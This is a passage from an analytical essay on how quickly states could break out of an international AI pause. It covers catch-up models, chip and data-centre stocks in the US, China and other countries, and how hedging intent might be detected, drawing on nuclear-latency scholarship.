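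These rates may not be right for a state that is behind. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the training compute needed to match a level someone else has already reached may fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. At sixty times a year, the 330-day run would take five and a half days after one year. A commenter on the post pointed out that training compute is an incomplete measure, because recent "reasoning" models do more of their computing when they answer. Still, a follower matching a rival's present level and a leader advancing the frontier need separate rates, because using the slower rate for both would overstate the follower's breakout time.

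However, one finding suggests that sneak-out would be slower than the averages imply. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments in which most innovations gave small gains that did not depend on the size of the run, and together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more as training runs grow, so a small secret project would get much less from the same published literature than a large open one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but thinks it would only slightly slow self-accelerating AI research, given how companies probably measure their progress. He is discussing large companies, so his argument has little bearing on a hidden project with a few thousand chips.

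### Starting from someone else's model

The compute count assumes that a state trains a model from random weights, but any state can now start from a downloaded model instead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and within two weeks it posted the weights for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, judged it the best open-weight model. A state that starts from such a model skips most of the large training run. This is a little like holding a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, except that every other state has the same stock.

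Much of what remains is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices and gets feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Distillation and theft shorten breakout time further. A state that steals the weights of its rival's best model matches the rival as soon as it has copied them, so the usual calculation no longer applies. An analyst can only estimate breakout time assuming no theft and, separately, judge how likely theft is.

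The usual measure of a follower's position, how many months it trails the leader, is incomplete. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters for a pause is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. A follower that relied mostly on the leader would lose much of its speed when the leader stopped.

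### Has research itself sped up?

All of this takes the rate of progress as given, but that rate may have changed in 2026. The best public evidence is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

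*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's own perplexity record and proposes that developers use perplexity to set shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

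One explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research, so each model shortens the wait for the next. Another analysis on METR's site, a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, supports a moderate version of this. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

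LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation for the break in OpenAI's curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then apply its delayed improvements together and run them on computing capacity it had not been using. On this reading, the jump is a one-off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) raises a similar doubt about capability scores. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Coding agents were still poor at the time of the first doubling, which casts doubt on AI assistance as the explanation for the second. Both companies may instead have learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale,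 a year apart.

The data have problems too. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The post also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite coming almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable, so pretraining loss captured almost none of OpenAI's progress in between.

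In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much models improve for reasons other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, using each model's pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35 and 75 per cent) did not come from better pretraining. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over to the closed frontier, particularly if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into other kinds of improvement. It is still the most useful number here for a breakout estimate. A state that obeyed a cap on pretraining could continue to approach the line at something like half its usual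 speed.

The rival explanations lead to different forecasts. If the 2026 jump was a one-off, followers can copy the methods behind it, and the rate will then settle down. If AI is speeding up research, the rate will keep rising and depend more and more on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as models take over research, more compute lets developers run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, so the American lead in chips, which he puts at nine to one, becomes a lead in research speed. The existing data fit either explanation, so a breakout estimate based on only one is too confident.

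### Gan's catch-up time

Gan's model combines several of these factors in one formula for the time a follower needs to match a leader that has stopped.

Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap G on some scale of capability. The follower advances by its own research at a speed a, and by diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to copy, and fades as the follower draws level. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

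dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The time to close it is therefore the sum, over every small step from the initial gap G₀ down to zero, of the step divided by the speed at that point:

T* = ∫ dG/(a + δG) = (1/δ) ln((a + δG₀)/a) = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

At the moment of the halt, u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. A follower with u = 4 gets four units of progress from the leader for each unit it produces itself.

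Observers usually quote the lead in months, not on a capability scale. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt covers G₀ at speed a + δG₀, so the lead is G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves only u:

T*/lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

This ratio is always above 1, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months. Gan takes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The ratio is then 2, which gives u ≈ 3.9. Diffusion supplies u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80 per cent. The formula for T* gives δ ≈ 0.133, so diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower would need more than 29 months to cover the original gap by its own research alone.

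After six months, the length of the original lead, the follower has closed 69 per cent of the gap. Closing the remaining 31 per cent takes another six months, because the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its slow home programme for the rest.

The 80 per cent figure is calculated from the lead and the catch-up time, so it is not a separate finding about how much China or any other follower depends on the leader. The AI Futures Project gave the lead as a range of four to eight months. If the catch-up time is held at twelve months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58 per cent. A nine-month catch-up time with a six-month lead would also give 58 per cent. There is no direct evidence for the twelve months, because no one has observed a frontier developer stop and measured how long its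 followers took to catch up.

Gan's division also differs from that of tilmanr and Schaeffer, who count smuggled chips as derived from the leader's country. In Gan's formula, chips contribute to the follower's own research, and their effect does not fade as the gap closes. An analyst who used a high share of American-derived capability as the value for diffusion in that formula would therefore overestimate the catch-up time.

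The formula also covers a leader that slows down instead of stopping, which is the case tilmanr and Schaeffer care about. If the leader moves at speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. With the numbers above, a leader that halved its speed would never lose its lead, but the gap would shrink towards 37 per cent of its original size. The longest it could then halt without losing its lead would fall from twelve months to just under seven.

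### When chips pile up during a pause

The simple formula treats the follower's own speed as constant. Gan's full model lets it grow, which matters most during a pause that everyone obeys. Both sides stop improving their AI models, so the capability gap stays fixed, but they keep installing chips to serve customers. If the follower then cheats, it faces the same gap as on the first day of the pause but has more chips to close it.

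Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. After one year of compliance, the follower has four times the compute and can do research twice as fast. After two years, it has sixteen times the compute and can do research four times as fast. Doubling a halves u, so the simple formula gives a window of 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 after two. The full model, in which the follower's chips and models also improve during the dash, gives 8.61 and 5.74. The window shrinks by a little over half in two years, although a comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change.

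The same problem arises with uranium. If the Iran deal had capped the stockpile but let Iran keep installing centrifuges, the breakout time would have fallen even though every inspection found the permitted 300 kilograms. The deal also capped the number of centrifuges.

Gan's variants keep the follower six months behind and change only the source of its progress. Among these, compute accumulation does more harm when the follower relies less on the leader.

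| Follower, six months behind | Catch-up at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No diffusion, 71% of the leader's research capacity | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

For two countries with equal models, Gan asks how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive lead. Time to catch up is not a useful measure here, since any secret advance puts the cheater ahead. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed work at the start of a pause, it takes 7.0 months one year into the pause and 3.9 months two years in.

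In the same calibration, whether the follower wins depends on which milestone counts. A follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause, while the leader waited throughout, would pass the leader's frozen model after twelve months. It would still lose the race to build a model that surpasses scientists in every field, because once ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader would restart on schedule and reach that milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. Whether a shrinking window would lead either government to cheat depends on payoffs and monitoring costs, which Gan models in a separate game.

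### What Gan had to assume

Gan is explicit that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any country's capabilities.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Catch-up time at the start | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Return on research compute | Four times the compute, twice the speed | Gan's assumption |
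| Help from better models | Research ten times as fast at the end as at the start | Gan's assumption |
| Diffusion rate in the full model | 10.6% of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
| Diffusion's share at the start | 81% | Follows from the fit |

Compute growth is the input most open to challenge. Gan uses a rate of fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the dollar value of OpenAI's compute stock grew about 2.2-fold a year up to mid-2025, and expected growth to slow because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. Dollar values understate growth in operations because chips also improve, but the slower rate is a reasonable test. With 2.2 in the simple formula, the catch-up time is 9.7 months after one year and 7.7 after two, instead of 8.2 and 5.1, so the window still shrinks, but more slowly. A pause might also weaken the incentive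 to buy chips, a response Gan leaves out.

Other inputs matter less than one would expect. When Gan doubled the length of the full-speed path from 18 months to 36 and refitted the model, the catch-up time after two years of compliance rose only from 5.74 to 5.80 months, partly because the refitted model must still start with a catch-up time of twelve months. The conclusion that the window shrinks is much firmer than any date because it depends only on the follower doing some research of its own and continuing to accumulate chips.

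### No significant quantity

The IAEA's 25 kilograms may be twice what a skilled designer needs, but the uncertainty is limited and the physics doesn't change. AI has no comparably stable threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2027 would be equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, three times what went into DeepSeek-V3. A treaty with an unchanged threshold would then permit a model its drafters had meant to ban. The draft treaty sensibly provides for adjusting the threshold, but this means negotiating the limit repeatedly. Pretraining loss is also hard to use as a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

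An inspector who knows a country's uranium stock and enrichment machines can calculate the time remaining to within weeks, because enriched uranium does not help to enrich more. A better AI model, however, makes the next one easier to build. On Gan's full-speed path, the first half of the distance from automated engineering to a model that outdoes scientists in every field takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three. A government that placed its rival a quarter of the way along would expect seven months' warning, but it would have only three if the rival were halfway.

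## Deciding whether a state is an AI hedger

To judge whether a state is an AI hedger, an analyst has to establish what the state could do and whether its government is deliberately holding that capacity in reserve. A short breakout time is not enough to make a state a hedger. Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon within months, yet scholars disagree about whether it has a policy of keeping the option open. Political scientists studying nuclear programmes have had much more success establishing capacity than intent.

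### How scholars measure nuclear latency

The simplest measure of nuclear latency is whether a state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists these plants around the world from 1939 to 2012 and counts a state as latent in any year it had at least one. For each plant, it records the type, the years of operation, the size (laboratory, pilot or commercial) and whether the state kept it secret.

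The list puts fissile material first, as Sagan had recommended, and other scholars can check it plant by plant. But it counts a laboratory that separates grams of plutonium the same as a commercial plant unless the user leaves out small sites, and it doesn't cover warheads or missiles. With laboratories included, Yugoslavia qualifies by 1966 because of the Vinča institute, eight years before the meeting where officers told its scientists to start a weapons programme.

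Bradley Smith and William Spaniel replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. Their index, ν-CLEAR, treats a state's nuclear proficiency as something nobody can observe directly, and infers it from many activities that people can observe, such as running a reactor or reprocessing fuel. Examiners use the same statistical method to infer a pupil's ability from questions of different difficulty. In a model of this kind, the probability that state i carries out activity j is

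Pr = 1 / (1 + exp[−β_j(θ_i − α_j)])

Here θ is the state's proficiency, α is the difficulty of the activity, and β is how sharply the activity separates proficient states from the rest. A computer searches for the values that best fit the historical record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a state's proficiency is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Reprocessing is difficult (α = 2) and informative (β = 2), so a state at 3 does it with probability 0.88 and a state at 1 with probability 0.12. If the analyst finds a reprocessing plant, the odds rise to more than seven to one in favour of 3. Uranium mining is easier (α = 0) and less informative (β = 0.3), so the probabilities are 0.71 for a state at 3 and 0.57 for a state at 1, and finding a mine raises the odds only to about five to four. An index that adds up activities would give the mine and the plant one point each.

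This method needs data on many states over many years, and the activities it measures must keep the same meaning. A reprocessing plant was as good a sign of proficiency in 1990 as in 1970, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s put a company near the front in 2023 and is ordinary now. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. For AI, a dated list of facilities and stocks is more useful than a score.

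BCG (2026), a consultancy, gives countries a composite AI score based on 19 variables covering capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, and concludes that China has continued to close the gap on compute. Estimates that track chips suggest that the gap is widening. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's work with customs records, puts the American share of newly acquired AI compute at 72 per cent since 2022 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The chip figures are the better guide to how quickly a state could train a model.

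### Chips in the United States and China

The closest thing in AI to an enrichment plant is a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of these had more than 60 entries by July 2026, either running or under construction. China had three of the top 60. The listed sites represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a count of large sites modelled on Fuhrmann and Tkach's method would miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

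Estimates of the whole stock give a similar ranking. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 reports that China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, because it relies more on weaker chips. Chip counts that ignore type are therefore misleading in the same way as centrifuge counts that don't separate IR-1s from more advanced machines.

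Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which puts its total at around 2 million at that date. If China had a tenth of the world total of 44 million in mid-2026, its total would be over 4 million. The two figures have different dates and come from different methods, and "two to four million" is about as precise as the public evidence allows.

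A state could do more with such a stock if more of it were in one place. At the rate used for the earlier breakout estimates, 2 million H100s working together would finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 17 days. China's chips are spread across many companies and buildings, so the size of its largest sites matters as much as the total.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured one of the largest data centres, a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building, because a building's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers use. They excluded one of the three zones because it had far too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with a combined capacity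 of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour over a cooling tower suggested that three of the buildings were running.

They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

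Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, equivalent to some 1.1 million H100s. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about a month there and more than thirteen months at Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the uncertainty does not affect the conclusion. Colossus 2 also has more capacity than all 907,000 of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

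The site is growing, but slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 104,000 for December and 141,000 for early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match it. They could only examine campuses they knew about, so they could have missed a secret site intended for a sneak-out.

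Horinger is also an example of using more electricity to make up for less efficient chips. It draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts. Each of those chips is worth about 2.5 H100s, so Abilene needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. *In the AI race with the US* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as China's one advantage, pointing to its vast construction of new power supply. Running less efficient chips uses up some of that advantage.

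### Keeping the stock up to date

Uranium enriched in 1990 would still work in a bomb today, but chips lose their value quickly, and operators replace them every three to six years. If a state stopped buying chips while others carried on, its stock would shrink in one year to 40 per cent of its former size relative to quarterly world sales. A nuclear hedger can build up its material and then wait, but an AI hedger would have to keep buying or making chips for as long as it wanted the option.

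China could not do this from its own factories on anything like the American scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, because each Nvidia chip will by then do far more with the same memory.

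The United States also depends on foreign production. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, which is how Epoch AI could track them through customs records. In Epoch AI's model, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Sagan observed that no nuclear power has shown complete self-sufficiency, and the same seems to hold for AI. Both countries could train a great deal with their installed chips before a broken supply chain stopped them.

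### Models, money and people

Developers outside the United States and China have little presence at the frontier. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models to organisations in those two countries. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American ones. He also compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

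Researchers are the hardest item to count, since they move between countries and employers. BCG credits much of the American lead to talent and capital. A list of companies can't replace a count of people who have carried out a frontier training run, because a country can have hundreds of firms selling AI applications and nobody who could train the underlying model. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies. China and the United States were the biggest markets, and most of the other economies specialised in only a few of the five layers they mapped.

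### Six smaller holders

Each of the remaining states has some, but not all, of what frontier AI requires. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated for ten countries how long a large operator typically needs to get from project approval to running chips. They warn that each figure is uncertain but think the ranking of countries is meaningful. China's figure in the table comes from Horinger and counts from the start of work on the building's shell, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

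| State | Chips in the country | Time to bring a large site into use | Strongest other assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72% of AI compute since 2022 | 24 months | Leading models, chip design, capital |
| China | About 10% | About 24 months | Near-frontier models, its own chips, electricity |
| United Arab Emirates | Large sites, mainly for foreign companies | 22 months | Capital, energy |
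| Britain | Small | 34 months | Researchers |
| France | Small, with gigawatt-scale plans | 2 to 3 years | Nuclear electricity, one notable developer |
| Japan | Small | No estimate | Chip-making equipment and materials |
| South Korea | No major known cluster in June 2026 | 40 months | High-bandwidth memory |
| India | Small | 2 to 3 years | Engineers |

The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less compute than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly a fifteenth as many as Horinger. France's gigawatt-scale projects will, at best, match what the leading companies built years earlier.

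South Korea and Japan are stronger in the supply chain than in computing. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei lacks. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and find that Japanese firms take part in a broad range of them, though with few firms in each layer. Supplying parts gives a government influence over other states' programmes but does not let it train a model. Its position is closer to that of a country that makes centrifuge components but has no enrichment plant.

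India has the workforce but builds slowly. The American company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land. OpenAI got the larger first phase of Abilene running in thirteen months.

### Does a foreign-owned data centre count?

The United Arab Emirates has a far stronger position in AI by location than by ownership. American companies are building very large clusters there, including one for OpenAI. For every country they study, Liu and Turobov record separately what its companies supply and what takes place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link shows that the government is in control.

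Fuhrmann and Tkach's list assigns enrichment plants to the state where they are located, which is reasonable because the host's police could occupy them. Foreign ownership has proved a weak claim to a plant's output. Iran bought an indirect share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the 1970s, but France controlled what left the plant and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it.

A government that seized a foreign data centre would get the chips, the building and the power supply. It might not get any model weights, because the owner could keep them elsewhere or delete them. It would lose the owner's engineers, software support and replacement chips, and would probably never attract another such foreign investor. These losses might not matter for a single training run if the government had its own team ready and could keep the machines going for a month or two. Over several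 years, the hardware would age and nobody would service it.

An analyst should therefore count foreign-owned chips as capacity only where the host has people who could use them against the owner's wishes, and should add the time needed to take over. The UAE has some such people, as its state-backed institutes have trained and published their own models, though none at the frontier. Seizing the chips it hosts would give it a plausible but slow and extremely costly route to one large training run. A host without a capable team would gain only the ability to stop the owner from using the site.

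Company announcements are a poor guide to what data centres a country hosts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of a data centre at Ajman in the UAE, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' public statements, and finds inconsistencies at both sites. Hosting data centres also puts a state in danger without giving it control over them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged war would move the UAE from first to sixth in their ranking of ten countries as places to build.

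Chips that a state's companies rent abroad raise the same question. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This capacity would add almost nothing to an open breakout, because the cloud providers would cut off access, probably within hours. It might add a good deal to a sneak-out, in which the customer would look like any other until the run ended.

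That access may be closing anyway. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, describes simultaneous American moves in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. He expects the American lead to widen to nine months, from between three and six.

A state may also host a leading AI lab that a foreign company owns. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Its researchers could change employers without leaving the city, and a British government could hire some of them in an emergency, but they could not bring Google's chips with them. Estimates of Britain's capacity can therefore easily be too high if they count only scientists and too low if they count only machines.

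### Four signs of intent

Levite and Dalton list four features that threshold states share. The state intends to reach the threshold and, at least for now, go no further, even if nobody has fully spelled this out. It has a programme to acquire the technical and military means. It has a plan to turn those means into weapons quickly once its leaders decide to. And it has some idea of how to benefit, at home or abroad, from its position.

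All four are hard to observe, and even the most dramatic evidence, such as a nuclear test or preparations for one, can mislead. In 1977 Soviet and American intelligence found South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert before it had made any highly enriched uranium. Under pressure it did not test, but it then secretly built several bombs. Brazil prepared two test shafts but never used them or built a bomb, and it sealed one of the shafts in 1990. India exploded a device in 1974 but did not begin making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

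Public statements help mainly with the fourth feature. On television in February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. He clearly wanted foreigners to conclude that Iran could build a bomb, but an official who boasts of a capability may be exaggerating it. Levite and Dalton add that insiders can mislead their own leaders, as Iraqi scientists misled Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts often judge a programme by their own country's experience, which may be decades old.

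The table lists evidence about AI for each of the four features. Most entries in the last column describe things no government is known to have done.

| Feature | Evidence in nuclear cases | Equivalent evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to stop at the threshold | Leaders renounce the bomb but keep the plants | A government tells developers to stay below a level they could pass |
| Programme | Enrichment, warhead and missile work | Clusters and teams beyond what customers or research need |
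| Plan to convert | Test site, separately stored components | Legal powers and rehearsals for taking over private chips |
| Concept for using the status | Hints to allies or enemies | Officials cite unused capacity when bargaining |

### Why AI hides intent better than uranium

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to control than others. They observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with civilian value, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They point to how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

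The first property determines how much an inspector needs to see. If military items look different from civilian ones, a satellite photograph or a brief visit may be enough; otherwise, the inspector has to examine how people use them. The second determines what else the inspector will learn. Inspecting a technology confined to a few special buildings exposes few other secrets, but inspecting one found throughout industry and the armed forces could expose many. The worst case for an agreement is a widespread technology whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, because the inspections needed to catch cheating would reveal more than governments would accept.

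Inspectors can distinguish civilian from military uranium enrichment fairly well by the enrichment level, and they see little unrelated activity because the work happens in a few plants that do little else. With chips, it is much harder to tell the uses apart or to limit what inspectors see. Large training runs for a commercial chatbot and a military planning model use the same machines, and much of the difference lies in the training data and in how people use the model afterwards. The same data centres also serve banks, hospitals and government departments, so an inspector who could examine every job would see the business of much of the economy.

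Capacity is weaker evidence of intent in AI than in the nuclear case. A state that enriches uranium to 60 per cent has no good civilian explanation for it, but a state that builds a million-chip cluster can point to companies that want to sell access to the resulting model.

The best available sign of hedging may be a government leaving expensive computing capacity idle. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and a year's delay costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, so no ordinary owner would leave one idle. A government that paid for a large cluster, kept it off the market and retained a team capable of using it would have to be holding it in reserve. The reserve might be for another crisis, such as a cyberattack, so this sign would still need support from one of the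 other features.

### Racing, and the missing line

There is a serious objection to calling any state an AI hedger today. A hedger holds back from a step it could take, but no agreement or settled custom sets a level of AI that states should not pass, and American and Chinese companies train the most capable models they can. On this view, the United States and China are in a race, and most other countries are their customers.

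Hedging does not require a treaty, and the objection goes too far if it assumes otherwise. India and Israel never joined the NPT, yet by Levite and Dalton's account both spent years at or near the threshold. They had a clear line to stop short of because a bomb is a distinct object that a state either has or lacks, and a test makes it public. AI has no equally visible step. Automated AI research is probably the nearest, but it is hard to see from outside.

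The more important part of the objection, about behaviour, seems right. If a hundred thousand more chips arrived tomorrow, a hedger and its companies would leave them idle or use them for customers while deliberately keeping their models behind. The United States and China would train larger models, as would Britain, France, South Korea or India if they could. South Korea's government has said it wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Lack of chips is holding these states back, and none of them shows the first of the four features, the intention to stop.

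That could change immediately if the two leaders agreed to halt above some level of capability, because their chips, teams and unreleased models would still exist. Based on the capacity figures above, both could resume a very large training run within weeks, less than the three to six months that define a nuclear threshold state. Neither would need to have planned this. Levite and Dalton allow for such a route in nuclear cases, where a state may settle for the threshold as a late compromise rather than aim for it from the start.

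Large chip holdings would not prove that a state is hedging. A state with many chips and many customers has latent capacity because of its commercial industry, as a country with a big civilian nuclear industry does. Evidence that it was deliberately keeping an option open would be assets it kept with little commercial reason, such as a frontier research team with no permitted work, stored checkpoints of a half-finished model, or a reserved cluster. Refusing a limit on the total number of chips would be weak evidence, since the limit would also cost its companies money.

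The compute limit would determine which other states counted as latent. The draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Isambard-AI, a British university machine with 5,400 chips, could complete a run of that size in about six days, so Britain could break the treaty within a week. At a limit of 10²⁷, the same machine would need more than sixteen years. The six-day run would matter less than this suggests, because anyone can already download an open model trained on more compute. A low limit would make dozens of countries potential violators without showing that any of them could catch up with the leaders.

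### Sovereign AI as a hedge against suppliers

Many governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning chips, data centres and models under national control. Officials often present these programmes as protection in case a foreign supplier cuts them off, raises prices or changes what its models will do. This is a kind of hedging, but unlike nuclear hedging, it guards against a supplier and doesn't involve holding back from a forbidden capability.

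Narang's insurance hedger is the closest nuclear comparison. Losing access to American models or chips would push a sovereign-AI state to rely on its alternative, much as losing the American guarantee might push Japan or South Korea towards a bomb. South Korean politicians openly argue for nuclear latency in those terms. But the sovereign-AI state uses its alternative every day and wants it to be as good as possible, rather than holding it in reserve.

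Most of these programmes offer limited insurance because they depend on the suppliers they are meant to replace. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would provide more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. This would let Korean developers train their own models but leave them dependent on Nvidia for the next generation of chips. The same year, France announced €109 billion of planned AI investment, much of it from Emirati and Canadian investors. India's government approved a national AI mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over several years, less than Microsoft spent in an average week of 2025.

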